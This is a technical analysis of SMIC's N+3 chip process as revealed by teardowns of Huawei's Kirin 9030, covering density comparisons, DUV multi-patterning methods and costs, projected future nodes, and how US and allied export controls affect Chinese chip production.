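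The comparison of whole cells is much less favourable to SMIC. Gate pitch times cell height is 12,996 nm² on N+3 and 8,000 nm² (50 × 160) on 18A's dense library, so N+3 has 38% fewer transistors per square millimetre. About three-quarters of this gap comes from cell height and the rest from gate pitch. Besides backside power, Intel has a new type of transistor that helps make cells shorter. It replaces the side-by-side fins with a single stack of ribbons, each completely surrounded by the gate.

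The gap is smaller for the cells that Panther Lake mostly uses. 18A's fast library has a density of about 164 MTr/mm², which puts N+3 31% behind. However, Bohr density doesn't measure how tightly cells are packed in finished designs. Backside power lets Intel pack them more tightly because signal wires no longer have to avoid the power grid. This may be why Patel, Koch and Wong (2025), in *Intel 18A Details & Cost, Future of DRAM 4F2 vs 3D*, expected 18A to be only slightly less dense than N3P, although the table's figures are 18% apart.

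### Two verdicts that agree

TechInsights concluded in December 2025 that SMIC's N+3 falls well short of commercial 5 nm processes, while Ahmad and Wagner consider it level with TSMC's N6. The two findings are compatible, because TSMC's N5 is 28% denser than N6 and N+3 is only about a fifth of the way from N6 to N5.

TechInsights' assessment fits TSMC better than Samsung, because TSMC's N5 is 21% denser than SMIC's N+3, while Samsung's 5LPE is only 12% denser. Samsung's later 4LPE, which Angstronomics puts at 136.5 MTr/mm², is almost as dense as N5, and TechInsights may have been referring to a later Samsung process.

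Both laboratories also doubt that N+3 is easy to manufacture, although neither can measure yield in a teardown. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* quotes Rajesh Krishnamurthy, an analyst at TechInsights, who expects "significant yield challenges" because SMIC prints such fine wires without EUV. Ahmad and Wagner think N+3 is behind N6 in maturity and cost.

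N+3 and N6 have similar densities, but the two foundries achieve them very differently. TSMC uses EUV on some layers and spaces its M0 wires 40 nm apart. SMIC packs its M0 wires more tightly and places the contact to each gate directly over the transistor, which N6 doesn't do. SMIC's fins are also slimmer, about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide compared with 7.8 times on N6, and less rounded at the top. Slim fins help the gate control the current, so if the Kirin 9030 wastes power, the shape of its fins probably isn't the cause.

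### Memory cells

Bohr density leaves out SRAM, the memory in caches. Foundries compare SRAM by the area of the smallest cell that stores one bit, which has six transistors. Ahmad and Wagner didn't find this cell in their slices of the Kirin 9030, so they estimated its size from a larger eight-transistor cell, which they measured at 0.0463 µm².

| Process | Smallest SRAM cell (µm²) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
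| SMIC N+2 | about 0.032 | Estimated from the shrink to N+3 |
| TSMC N7 | 0.027 | Published |
| SMIC N+3 | 0.026 | Estimated from a measured larger cell |
| Samsung 5LPE | 0.026 | Published |
| Intel 3 | 0.024 | Published |
| TSMC N5 | 0.021 | Published |
| Intel 18A | 0.021 | Published |

By this measure N+3 has caught up with Samsung's 5 nm process, but its cell is 24% larger than those of N5 and 18A. The gap to Intel is much smaller than it is for logic because SRAM has nearly stopped shrinking. Patel and colleagues note that 18A's cell is the same size as those of TSMC's N5 and the much newer N3E. SMIC is further behind in the larger cells that designers use where speed matters most. Ahmad and Wagner estimate 0.0337 µm² for N+3, while Wccftech lists 0.023 µm² for 18A.

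Ahmad and Wagner put the overall reduction in SRAM area since N+2 at about 19%, in line with the smaller cache blocks in the die photographs. TSMC's recent generations have brought little or no reduction, but SMIC started further behind. If the cells shrank as much as the blocks around them, N+2's cell measured about 0.032 µm², almost a fifth larger than the 0.027 µm² WikiChip lists for TSMC's N7, a process of the same class. Most of SMIC's gain therefore only brought it to where TSMC had been in 2018.

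### What the Kirin 9030 does with its transistors

*Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes the teardown as showing continued progress in density but a significant gap in efficiency. The Kirin 9030 is no longer Huawei's best phone chip. It now powers the cheapest Mate 90, while the top model has the stacked 9050 Pro (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*). But the 9030 is a better test of N+3 than the 9050 Pro because its performance doesn't depend on stacking.

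The prime core, the largest in the Kirin 9030, is 21% smaller than in the Kirin 9020, excluding its private cache, and the medium cores are 22% smaller. Smaller standard cells account for roughly four-fifths of these reductions, and design changes for the rest. Design changes contributed more to shrinking the graphics processor's compute units, which are 28% smaller even though Huawei added ray-tracing hardware. Huawei used the saved space for a fourth medium core, two more graphics units and larger caches.

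The chip is still slow for a flagship of late 2025. Ahmad and Wagner put it level with Android flagships from about three years earlier. They also compared the prime core, which runs at up to 2.75 GHz, with the best cores from Apple and Arm in tests of integer arithmetic. A core's speed is the work it does in each clock cycle times the number of cycles per second, so dividing the overall lead by the lead per cycle gives the part that comes from a faster clock:

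| Core | Work per cycle, relative to the Kirin 9030 | Overall speed | Implied clock speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M1 (2020) | 1.35× | 1.57× | 1.16× |
| Arm C1 Ultra | 1.45× | 2.0× | 1.4× |
| Apple M5 | 1.6× | 2.7× | 1.7× |

The M1 is the most useful comparison because it draws about the same power as Huawei's core, 4.5 watts, and is made on TSMC's N5 process. About two-thirds of its performance lead comes from doing more work per cycle, which depends mainly on design, and the rest comes from a faster clock. Huawei's core does about as much work per cycle as Arm's Cortex-X2, a 2021 design.

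SMIC's process may account for more than a third of the gap. A core that does more per cycle needs more transistors and normally uses more power. The M1 core does more per cycle and runs faster without drawing more power, which is possible because its process uses less energy per switch. Nobody has published tests of the same core on both N+3 and N5, so any exact split between process and design would be a guess.

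One of Apple's low-power cores is 20% faster than Huawei's prime core and uses 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does 5.4 times as much work per unit of energy. Only part of this gap comes from Apple's newer TSMC process. Apple also designed its core to save power, while Huawei has to run its biggest core at high clock speeds, which require a higher voltage and make the chip less efficient.

Compared with those in the Kirin 9020, the smallest cores are 45% more efficient at integer work, while the medium cores are 7% less efficient. Both types share a die and a process, so SMIC's move to N+3 can't explain the difference between them. It must come from how Huawei designed the cores and how fast it runs them. Both types also failed to hold their rated top speeds in tests, which could be a sign of limits on heat, power or stability.

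SMIC's process probably limits speed in at least one way. TSMC offers taller three-fin cells for fast circuits, but the Kirin 9030 seems to have only two-fin cells. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC 7nm HD and HP Cells, 2nd Gen 7nm* reports that on N7 the taller cells delivered around 10–13% more current in a Qualcomm phone processor. If SMIC's N+3 has no three-fin cells, Huawei can't use larger, faster cells in the few circuits that limit clock speed.

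Graphics, which can use many units in parallel, improved more. The graphics processor is 70–79% faster than its predecessor in two benchmarks. It has 50% more units and an 11% faster clock, which together would give a gain of about 67%, so most of the improvement comes from the extra units that the denser process made room for. The best phone chips are still 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast.

### How many years behind

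SMIC is about six years behind TSMC in density. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* dates the start of volume production to April 2018 for N7 and April 2020 for N5. N+3 is 25% denser than N7 and 18% less dense than N5, so TSMC passed SMIC's present density between those dates. The first phones with N+3 went on sale in late 2025, so the lag is between five and a half and about seven and a half years.

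The lag in efficiency is longer and harder to estimate. The M1 came out five years before the Kirin 9030 and still does 57% more work for about the same power, so the lag behind Apple is more than five years. Based on the table of cores, Apple's fastest core became about 1.7 times as fast between the M1 and the M5, or 11–12% faster per year. If Apple had improved at the same rate before 2020, a 57% lead would represent four more years, for a total of about nine. This estimate is crude, and the total would be lower if Apple improved faster before 2020. It also reflects both Huawei's design and SMIC's process, while the density lag reflects only the process.

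SMIC can increase density by placing features closer together, using more patterning steps and cleverer cell layouts, but this no longer automatically improves efficiency. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors needed proportionally less voltage, so efficiency improved with density. Angstronomics points out that shrinking the metal layers by brute force can even be harmful, because it leaves wires too thin to carry signals well. Since 2020, TSMC and Intel have worked on better transistors and wiring as well as density, and their customers have had more transistors to use for wider cores that can run at lower voltages.

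SMIC will probably fall more years behind TSMC even if the ratio of their transistor densities stays the same. Epoch AI expects TSMC's leading process to remain about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030. It also thinks Huawei will probably use SMIC's next process, N+4, for an accelerator due in late 2028. Ahmad and Wagner project that N+4 could reach 137.8 MTr/mm², almost exactly the density of TSMC's N5, which would by then be more than eight years old.

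## Making fine features without EUV light

SMIC prints N+3 chips with 193 nm light, yet their finest wires are 32.5 nm apart. It prints coarse lines and uses their edges as the template for finer ones. SMIC could in principle repeat the process to make even finer lines, but each layer made this way needs extra steps, and the added expense and errors probably limit SMIC more than optics does.

### The limit for one exposure

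The finest pattern that a lithography machine can print in one exposure follows from the Rayleigh criterion:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can collect, and k1 covers everything else, including the mask, the illumination and the light-sensitive film. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical limit for k1.

The limit exists because a mask of closely spaced lines splits the light into several beams, and the lines appear on the wafer only if at least two of those beams interfere there. Finer lines spread the beams to wider angles. Below a certain pitch, the lens catches only one beam, which lights the wafer evenly and prints nothing.

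In air, the numerical aperture can't exceed 1. Water between the lens and the wafer raises it, and the immersion scanner described in ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* reaches 1.35. With k1 at its limit, this gives

half-pitch = 0.25 × 193 nm ÷ 1.35 ≈ 35.7 nm

or a pitch of about 71.5 nm. Printing at exactly this pitch would leave no margin for errors in focus or exposure. Laser Focus World's *Production optical lithography equipment accomplishes the seemingly impossible* (2008) put the resolution of an earlier ASML scanner with the same aperture at 38 nm, a pitch of 76 nm. In practice, the limit is about 76 to 80 nm. ASML's later immersion scanners are faster and align layers better, but they can't print much finer lines in one exposure, because the wavelength and the aperture haven't changed.

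EUV machines have a smaller numerical aperture, usually 0.33, but their wavelength is 14 times shorter. Printing lines at a pitch of 32 nm therefore requires a k1 of 0.39, which is achievable with one EUV exposure.

### Halving and quartering the pitch

The most direct way past the limit is to print every second line, etch those lines into the layer below, and then print and etch the remaining lines in the gaps. Engineers call this LELE, for litho-etch-litho-etch. Two sets of lines with a pitch of 80 nm combine into one with a pitch of 40 nm. However, if the second exposure is slightly misaligned, all its lines shift sideways and the gaps become alternately too wide and too narrow.

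Self-aligned double patterning (SADP) avoids this problem because it prints all the lines from a single exposure:

1. The foundry prints lines at a pitch of, say, 80 nm and etches them into a temporary material. These lines are the cores, or mandrels.
2. It coats the cores and the gaps between them with a thin, even film.
3. It etches straight down, which removes the film from all horizontal surfaces but leaves it on the sides of the cores. The strips that remain are the spacers.
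4. It removes the cores. Each core leaves two spacers behind, so there are twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm.

In self-aligned quadruple patterning (SAQP), the foundry uses these spacers as new cores and repeats steps 2 to 4, which reduces the pitch to 20 nm.

In *Self-aligned quadruple patterning to meet requirements for fins with high density*, researchers tested this on transistor fins. They printed lines at a pitch of 90 nm, deposited silicon dioxide spacers, removed the cores with an oxygen plasma and then repeated the cycle. The resulting fins had a pitch of 22.5 nm, smaller than SMIC's. The spacing was off by only 0.5 nm on average, but roughness was harder to control. Each finished line had a fairly constant width but wandered slightly from side to side.

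SAQP takes only one exposure to make the lines, but it needs many other steps. According to Semiconductor Digest, a version presented by the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron adds two film depositions, two wet etches and four plasma etches. The accuracy of the finished pattern therefore depends as much on the deposition and etching machines as on the scanner.

### Which layers of N+3 need which method

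The pitches Ahmad and Wagner measured in the Kirin 9030 fit this arithmetic well. The table gives the pitch SMIC would have to print for each method.

| Layer | Finished pitch (nm) | Printed pitch for SADP (nm) | Printed pitch for SAQP (nm) | Likely method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4–M6 | 80–82 | – | – | One exposure |
| M2 | 40 | 80 | 160 | SADP |
| M1 | 38 | 76 | 152 | SADP |
| M0 | 32.5 | 65 | 130 | SAQP |
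| Fins | about 32 | 64 | 128 | SAQP |

SMIC can't make M0 or the fins with SADP, because it would have to print lines 64 or 65 nm apart, below the 71.5 nm limit. With SAQP, it can print them 128 or 130 nm apart, well above the limit. SADP is enough for M0 in TSMC's N6, because those wires are about 40 nm apart.

Ahmad and Wagner inferred the methods in the last column from the finished chip, and the method for M1 is open to dispute. According to an unsigned analysis on the SemiWiki forum, SMIC makes M1 with SAQP. Doubling would require a printed pitch of 76 nm, exactly the rated resolution of an immersion scanner, so either method is plausible.

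### Cutting the lines

Spacers produce long, unbroken parallel lines, but a circuit needs short wires that start and stop in particular places. The foundry therefore has to interrupt the lines with further exposures, using cut or block masks. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning EUV*, ASML's Michael Lercel explains that double patterning at a 38 nm pitch produces only lines and that any other shape requires additional exposures.

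A layer often needs more than one cut mask, because two cuts in neighbouring wires can be too close together for an immersion scanner to print at once. *First EUV lithography high volume manufacturing solution for N5 BEOL*, a paper from the Belgian chipmaking research institute imec, examined wires at a pitch of 32 nm, almost the same as SMIC's M0. Without EUV, that layer needed three cut masks.

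The SemiWiki analysis uses images of the gaps between wires to estimate how many exposures SMIC needs. For N+3, it estimates four or five for M0 (one for the lines and the rest for cuts), four for M1, and three each for M2 and M3. The total for these four lowest layers of wires is 14 or 15, not counting the vertical connections between them, compared with 14 for the same layers on N+2. On these estimates, the number of exposures hardly rises, and N+3 is harder to make mainly because M0 needs a second round of spacers.

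Whether M0 takes four or five exposures depends on how SMIC makes the cuts. An immersion scanner prints a very small rectangle as an ellipse, which can leave a ragged end on the wire or damage the wire next to it. Foundries can avoid this by filling neighbouring lines with materials that resist different etching chemicals. A cut can then be large enough to overlap two lines while removing only one of them, so the foundry needs fewer masks. A patent from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, describes using this method to make wires at a pitch of 28 nm with only two cut masks. According to the forum analysis, three cut masks are more realistic unless chip designers accept tighter restrictions.

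Quadruple patterning also gives designers less freedom to vary the width and spacing of wires. *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach*, by chentfred, describes a patent application that SMIC first filed in China in October 2024. The method combines SAQP with ordinary double exposure so that some features can have other sizes. The application doesn't show that SMIC uses the method in production.

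### Misaligned cuts and uneven wires

Each new exposure has to line up with the pattern already on the wafer, and the mismatch between them is the overlay error. A graph from ASML that Raaijmakers reproduces shows maximum errors of 0.7 and 0.8 nm for the NXT:2050i. These were ASML's best wafers, so errors in everyday production are probably larger.

In addition to overlay error, the edges of the cuts vary at random. When imec made the cuts with a single EUV exposure, misalignment and random variation together moved their ends by about 6 nm (three standard deviations). The layout could tolerate at most 8 nm before a cut left its own wire partly intact or pinched the next one. EUV is more prone to random variation than immersion lithography because each exposure delivers fewer photons, but with three or four immersion masks, each mask adds its own overlay error.

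The spacers don't need aligning, but their position depends on the width of the core. If SMIC prints the cores for M2 at a pitch of 80 nm, the centres of a core's two spacers should be 40 nm apart. This distance equals the width of the core plus the thickness of one spacer, so a core that is 2 nm too wide increases it to 42 nm and reduces the distance to the nearest spacer of the next core to 38 nm. This alternating error is called pitch walk. In SAQP, errors in the core and in both layers of spacers add to it.

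The Kirin 9030 shows signs of such unevenness. Ahmad and Wagner found M0 wires whose widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nm. Narrower wires have higher resistance, so signals travel along them more slowly. The trenches that hold the M0 wires also narrow more towards the bottom than those of M1 and M2. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps the copper fill the trench, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute the stronger narrowing on M0 to the tight pitch and the deeper, narrower shape of the trenches.

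### What multi-patterning costs

The best public comparison of mask counts comes from TSMC, which in 2019 presented a graph of relative numbers for several of its processes. WikiChip Fuse measured the bars and assumed that the 16 nm process used about 60 masks. That gives about 87 masks for N7, which doesn't use EUV, and 81 for the much denser N5, which does. A version of N5 without EUV would have needed 115, or 42% more. A SemiWiki article based on the same kind of graph put N7 at 78 masks and N5 at 70, so the absolute numbers are uncertain by at least 10%.

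No public source gives N+3's mask count. Its density is about halfway between N7's and N5's, so on WikiChip Fuse's scale the count is probably between 87 and 115. If the forum analysis is right that N+3 needs hardly any more exposures than N+2, the count is likely near the lower end.

Estimates of the cost in money come mainly from imec. McIntyre, De Bisschop and colleagues, in *Imec pushes the limits of EUV lithography single exposure*, compared three ways of making a chip with wires at a pitch of 32 nm:

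| Method | Wafer cost | Process steps |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion only | 100 | 100 |
| Immersion for the lines, EUV for cuts and vertical connections | 80 | about 40 |
| Single EUV exposures for the critical wires and connections | about 77 | about 20 |

A wafer made only with immersion would thus cost about 30% more than one made with single EUV exposures. Nearly all the saving comes from using EUV for the cuts and vertical connections. Using it for the lines too, in place of SAQP, saves only another 3%. SMIC's main handicap is therefore probably the many cuts and connections it has to make, since the lines themselves are fairly cheap.

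imec works with ASML on EUV, and its figures are calculations from a time when EUV was just entering production. Another article on SemiWiki argues that two immersion exposures are much cheaper than one EUV exposure, and that four are cheaper than two EUV exposures. It also says that double exposure with DUV uses half as much energy as a single EUV exposure, and quadruple exposure just under 85%. Both views could be right. Immersion may well be cheaper for a layer that needs two exposures, while imec's example needed one exposure for the lines, three for the cuts and several more for the vertical connections.

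Scanner time is a smaller part of the burden than one might expect. ASML rates the NXT:2050i at 295 wafers an hour, so exposing a wafer takes about 12 seconds, and a machine running nonstop could expose about 212,000 wafers a month. For a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month, one more exposure per wafer would use less than a tenth of one scanner's capacity. Real factories need more capacity than this because scanners stop for maintenance and don't always reach their rated speed.

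The many other steps take much longer. McIntyre and colleagues estimate that EUV can shorten the time to process a batch of wafers by days or weeks. This matters most while a foundry is improving a process, because its engineers have to wait for one batch to finish before they know what to change in the next. TSMC's experience fits this. According to AnandTech's *TSMC Manufacturing Update*, N5 reached better yields than the 7 nm family ever had, and TSMC largely credited the simpler manufacturing steps EUV allowed.

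Figures for SMIC's costs are much weaker. Asia Times, citing the Financial Times, reported that SMIC charged 40–50% more than TSMC for comparable processes and that its 7 nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) relayed industry claims of wafer costs up to 50% higher and a yield of one-third for 5 nm. These numbers are so similar that they may have the same origin. SMIC's high prices are also poor evidence of high costs, because Huawei has few other foundries to choose from.

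### Density from cell design

SMIC also shrinks its cells without printing finer lines. Engineers call this design-technology co-optimisation, because cell designers and process developers have to agree on each change. Ahmad and Wagner identify three such measures on N+3.

SMIC gives each transistor only two fins, while the first processes with fins used three or four. This saves height but reduces speed.

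Placing each gate's contact directly above the transistor also saves height. This is riskier than putting the contact off to one side because the source and drain contacts are so close that a misplaced gate contact could touch them and cause a short circuit.

The single diffusion break between neighbouring cells saves width. Compared with a double break, it raises the calculated density of N+3 by 19%, almost as much as the total increase from N+2 to N+3. But it also makes a transistor's behaviour depend more on what is next to it. SMIC has to measure these effects and include them in the models that chip designers use, or circuits won't run as simulated.

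None of these ideas is new. Intel introduced the contact above the gate and the single break on its 10 nm process, also without EUV, and WikiChip Fuse describes both as part of TSMC's N5. SMIC can use each of them only once. A foundry that has already moved the gate contact can't move it again, and going from two fins to one would halve the current. Discussing TechInsights' findings in *Huawei’s Kirin 9030 Chip Is Testing The Limits Of DUV-Based Multi-Patterning Lithography*, Saleem similarly argues that design optimisation can bring only limited gains.

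### The projected N+4 and N+5

SMIC hasn't published dimensions for its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner worked out what they could look like if SMIC continued without EUV:

| | N+3 (measured) | N+4 (projected) | N+5 (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacted gate pitch | 57 nm | 54 nm | 53 nm |
| Cell height | 228 nm | 198 nm | 170 nm |
| Density (MTr/mm²) | 113.4 | 137.8 | 163.6 |
| Gain over the previous process | 22% | 22% | 19% |

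Most of the gain in N+4 would come from shorter cells. N+3 has five M0 wires between the power rails of each cell, and SMIC could go back to four, the number on N+2 and TSMC's N6. To fit the transistors into the shorter cell, SMIC would probably also have to narrow the gap between the two types of transistor, as Intel did on Intel 4 and TSMC did on its N3 family. Both changes make it harder to lay out and connect the transistors within a cell.

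The wires above would also have to change. N+3 fits 5.7 M2 wires per cell height. Keeping that number in a cell 198 nm high would require an M2 pitch of about 35 nm. SADP would then need a printed pitch of 70 nm, which is below the physical limit, so M2 would need SAQP.

M1 poses a similar problem. If SMIC keeps its ratio of three M1 wires to two gates, a gate pitch of 54 nm means an M1 pitch of 36 nm. Doubling would need a printed pitch of 72 nm, which is barely above the theoretical limit and too fine in practice. SMIC could switch to one M1 wire per gate and relax the pitch to 54 nm, but the cell would then have fewer M1 wires in addition to losing one on M0. N+4 would therefore use SAQP for the fins and two or three layers of wires. If Ahmad and Wagner are right about M1, N+3 uses it only for the fins and M0.

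The gate pitch of 54 nm looks like the easiest part, since Intel reached it on Intel 7 without EUV. According to the SemiWiki analysis, Intel used older immersion scanners than SMIC's best ones, so lithography may not be what has held SMIC at 57 nm. Ahmad and Wagner consider each change plausible on its own, but they expect the combination to make N+4 harder than N+3, with longer development, higher costs and less room for error.

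For N+5, shrinking the wires further would no longer be enough. Ahmad and Wagner suggest that SMIC could move the power wiring and the source and drain contacts to the back of the chip. Without power rails on the front, the cell height could shrink to 170 nm even if the M0 pitch relaxed slightly to about 34 nm. The cell would then be five M0 pitches tall, as in Intel's 18A. M0 would still need SAQP, because doubling would require a printed pitch of 68 nm, but M2 and M4 could become coarser and easier to print.

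The new difficulty would be processing the back of the wafer. SMIC would have to thin the silicon until it could reach the transistors from behind, align new patterns with structures on the other side, expose the contacts and add more layers of metal. N+5 would be about as dense as the fast cells on Intel's 18A but much more expensive to make. The gate pitch would contribute little to the increase in density, since even foundries with EUV have found that about 48 nm is the practical minimum.

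### Where DUV ends

Multi-patterning can make much finer lines than those in either projection. Imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* considers a third round of spacers, which divides the printed pitch by eight, and finds that immersion lithography could produce lines at a 16 nm pitch. The printed pitch would be 128 nm, the same as for SMIC's fins today. But the cuts and vertical connections would become even harder to place, so the result is little evidence that a foundry could make a whole chip this way.

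Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, said in an interview quoted by Asia Times that SMIC and Huawei could make 5 nm chips with their existing DUV machines and quadruple patterning, but at a very high cost. This agrees with Ahmad and Wagner's N+4, which would match TSMC's N5 in density. Experts cited in *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) think further advances are unlikely to be economically viable.

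The value of a shrink depends on the cost per working transistor, which is the cost of a wafer divided by the number of transistors on its good dies. N+4 would fit about 22% more transistors on a wafer than N+3. If a wafer cost 15% more to make, for example, a fall in yield from 50% to 47% would cancel the saving. SMIC might still go ahead, because Huawei can't buy denser chips elsewhere and may care more about total output than about cost. But the extra steps occupy machines, so a factory of a given size would finish fewer wafers.

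The SemiWiki analysis forecasts that SMIC will introduce a DUV version of N+4 in 2027 or 2028 and an EUV version as early as 2028. The EUV date depends on China having its own working EUV machine by then, which is much less certain than anything in SMIC's cell design. ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware, Bets on Radical 'Logic Folding' Architecture* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledged that China still depends on DUV while its researchers work on EUV.

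N+4 doesn't seem to have reached phones yet. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports one observer's reading of die photographs of the Kirin 9050 Pro, Huawei's stacked chip of autumn 2026. The observer concluded that SMIC made the logic die on N+3 and the memory die on the older N+2. Only a cross-section could confirm this.

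## What the export controls restrict and how they act on a factory

SMIC ordered an EUV machine from ASML in 2018, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, let ASML's export licence lapse the next year. Since then the United States, the Netherlands and Japan have restricted most of the other things an advanced chip factory needs, including older lithography machines, spare parts and engineers.

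Most of these rules slow a factory down or limit what it can make, but few could stop it. Without spare parts or skilled engineers, machines stand idle for longer and the factory finishes fewer wafers. A rule can also fail if the company owns another factory that the rule doesn't cover.

### What each rule denies

| Restricted supply | Main rules | Main effect on production |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Dutch licence refusal, since 2019 | Makes processes beyond 7 nm-class expensive |
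| Advanced immersion scanners | Dutch licence rules, September 2023 and September 2024 | Slows the building of new advanced lines |
| Other tools and parts for advanced factories | US rules, October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024; Japanese rule, July 2023 | Slows new lines and keeps machines idle for longer |
| American engineers | US rule, October 2022 | Delays installation, repairs and process improvements |
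| HBM | US rule, December 2024 | Limits finished accelerators, not logic wafers |
| Foreign foundry services | US rule, January 2025 | Sends Chinese chip designers to SMIC |
| Design software | US rule, August 2022 | Hinders future types of transistor |

The US rule of October 2022 covers any factory in China that makes advanced chips, whoever owns it. For logic chips, "advanced" means a 16/14 nm node or below, or any transistor that isn't flat, so all of SMIC's FinFET processes qualify. A supplier that knows its goods are going to such a factory needs a licence for anything under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary valve. American citizens and permanent residents also need a licence to help the factory, even if they work for a foreign company. Within days of the rule's publication, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

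The United States added more types of tools to its export controls in October 2023 and about two dozen more in December 2024. It also restricted parts for Chinese toolmakers, which are trying to replace the foreign machines. Japan has required licences for 23 types of equipment since July 2023. The Dutch rules of September 2023 covered ASML's better immersion scanners, and since 7 September 2024 ASML has also needed a licence for two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The article stresses that these are licence requirements, not a complete embargo, and that Dutch law doesn't generally forbid ASML from maintaining machines in Chinese factories.

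The memory rule can reduce the number of finished accelerators without affecting SMIC. Chinese companies had enough warning to stockpile foreign HBM before it took effect.

The foundry rule of January 2025 followed the discovery of TSMC dies in Huawei's accelerators. A foundry outside China must now presume that any logic die at 16/14 nm or below is for a restricted AI chip. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved the designer, or if an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The rule does not lower SMIC's output, but it increases the number of Chinese designers competing for SMIC's wafers, which is part of the reason Liang and Li consider those wafers so scarce.

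Design software has mattered less so far. The 2022 rule covers software for designing transistors whose gate completely surrounds the channel, as in Intel's 18A process, whereas SMIC's known processes all use fins. In May 2025 the US government went much further by telling the leading software companies to stop selling to China without a licence, but it withdrew the order in early July during trade talks.

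### How American law reaches a Dutch machine

The US government claims authority over goods that a Dutch company makes in the Netherlands and ships to Shanghai only if they contain American parts or technology. A foreign product normally falls under US rules for China if more than 25% of its value comes from controlled American parts. For certain immersion scanners bound for advanced factories, the October 2023 rule reduced this threshold to zero, so a single controlled American part was enough. The zero threshold applied only where the exporting country had no comparable control, and the Dutch government took over the licensing of these scanners in September 2024.

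The foreign direct product rule goes further, covering even products with no American parts if their makers used American software or equipment. Washington used this rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC, whose factories depend on American tools. In December 2024 it extended the rule to chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from the Netherlands, Japan and other countries with their own controls.

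Because of that exemption, a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker may be able to install or repair a tool in an advanced Chinese factory under its own country's rules, while an American competitor such as Applied Materials needs a US licence to do the same work. American toolmakers therefore lose sales, and the Chinese factory still gets its machine.

### Companies, sites and affiliates

The US government put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019 and SMIC in December 2020. Suppliers need a licence to sell American goods to a listed company. For SMIC, the government said it would refuse licences by default only for items uniquely needed to make chips at 10 nm and below. Very few tools fit that description, since the same immersion scanner can print the fine layers of a 28 nm chip and a 7 nm-class chip. In the six months to April 2021, the government approved licences worth nearly $42 billion for sales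 to SMIC. Suppliers often ship much less than a licence allows, but the approvals show that the listing was permissive at first.

The October 2022 rule was stricter, but its restrictions depended on what a factory made. A supplier could still sell many tools to a factory that produced only older chips, trusting the buyer not to use them for newer ones. In 2024 SemiAnalysis described neighbouring SMIC buildings in Shanghai that were joined by a bridge for moving wafers, with the strictest controls covering only one of the buildings. Such a bridge lets a company do the advanced steps in one building and everything else with tools in the other. In response, the December 2024 rule added more SMIC sites and other Chinese factories to the Entity List.

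A listed company can also try to avoid the restrictions by founding a subsidiary with a new name. In September 2025 the United States tried to prevent this with the affiliates rule, which automatically extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed companies. Suppliers would have had to investigate who owned their customers instead of checking names against a list. Six weeks later, Washington suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 as part of a trade truce with China.

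Hua Hong plans 7 nm-class production. If SMIC passes its process to another company, such as Hua Hong, restrictions that name SMIC's factories don't apply to the new lines. The October 2022 rule does apply, but only once suppliers know, or have reason to know, that the lines make advanced chips.

### Machines bought before a ban

Export controls apply to sales, shipments and services. They don't oblige SMIC to return a scanner or switch it off, so a machine that arrived legally in 2022 can still print N+3 wafers in 2026. For each type of tool, the number of wafers a factory can process in a month is roughly

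wafers per month = machines × wafer passes per machine ÷ passes per wafer

and the type with the least capacity limits the whole factory. A sales ban freezes the number of machines but doesn't reduce it. The loss of parts and engineers acts on the second term, the number of passes each machine completes. Multi-patterning increases the third.

Chinese companies had good reason to buy early, and they appear to have done so. China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14% in 2022 to 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. SEMI, the chip equipment industry's association, put spending on new equipment in China at about $37 billion in 2023 and almost $50 billion in 2024, the most of any country. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen to about a fifth, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), an article on a Dutch technology news site.

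These figures don't measure the stockpile. Part of the jump in 2023 came from Chinese orders that ASML hadn't had the capacity to fill earlier, while other customers were buying less. Many of the machines also went to factories that make older chips, and China's total includes foreign-owned factories. But a scanner bought for older chips could still be used for newer ones if the factory can move it and it is accurate enough. Huxiu puts the number of ASML immersion machines in China at about 343.

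### What the MATCH Act would change

The *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, is a bill in the US Congress that would restrict machines already installed as well as new sales. Congressman Michael Baumgartner and ten colleagues from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 2 April, and a bipartisan group of senators introduced a companion bill the same month.

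Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the original version of the bill would have banned exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, named five Chinese chip companies in its text, and given allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. After that, the United States would have extended its jurisdiction to the allies' machines. Huxiu lists SMIC, Hua Hong, Huawei and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC among the companies affected. It says the bill covers immersion lithography as well as tools for etching at very low temperatures, depositing cobalt, and making the vertical connections through silicon that stacked chips need.

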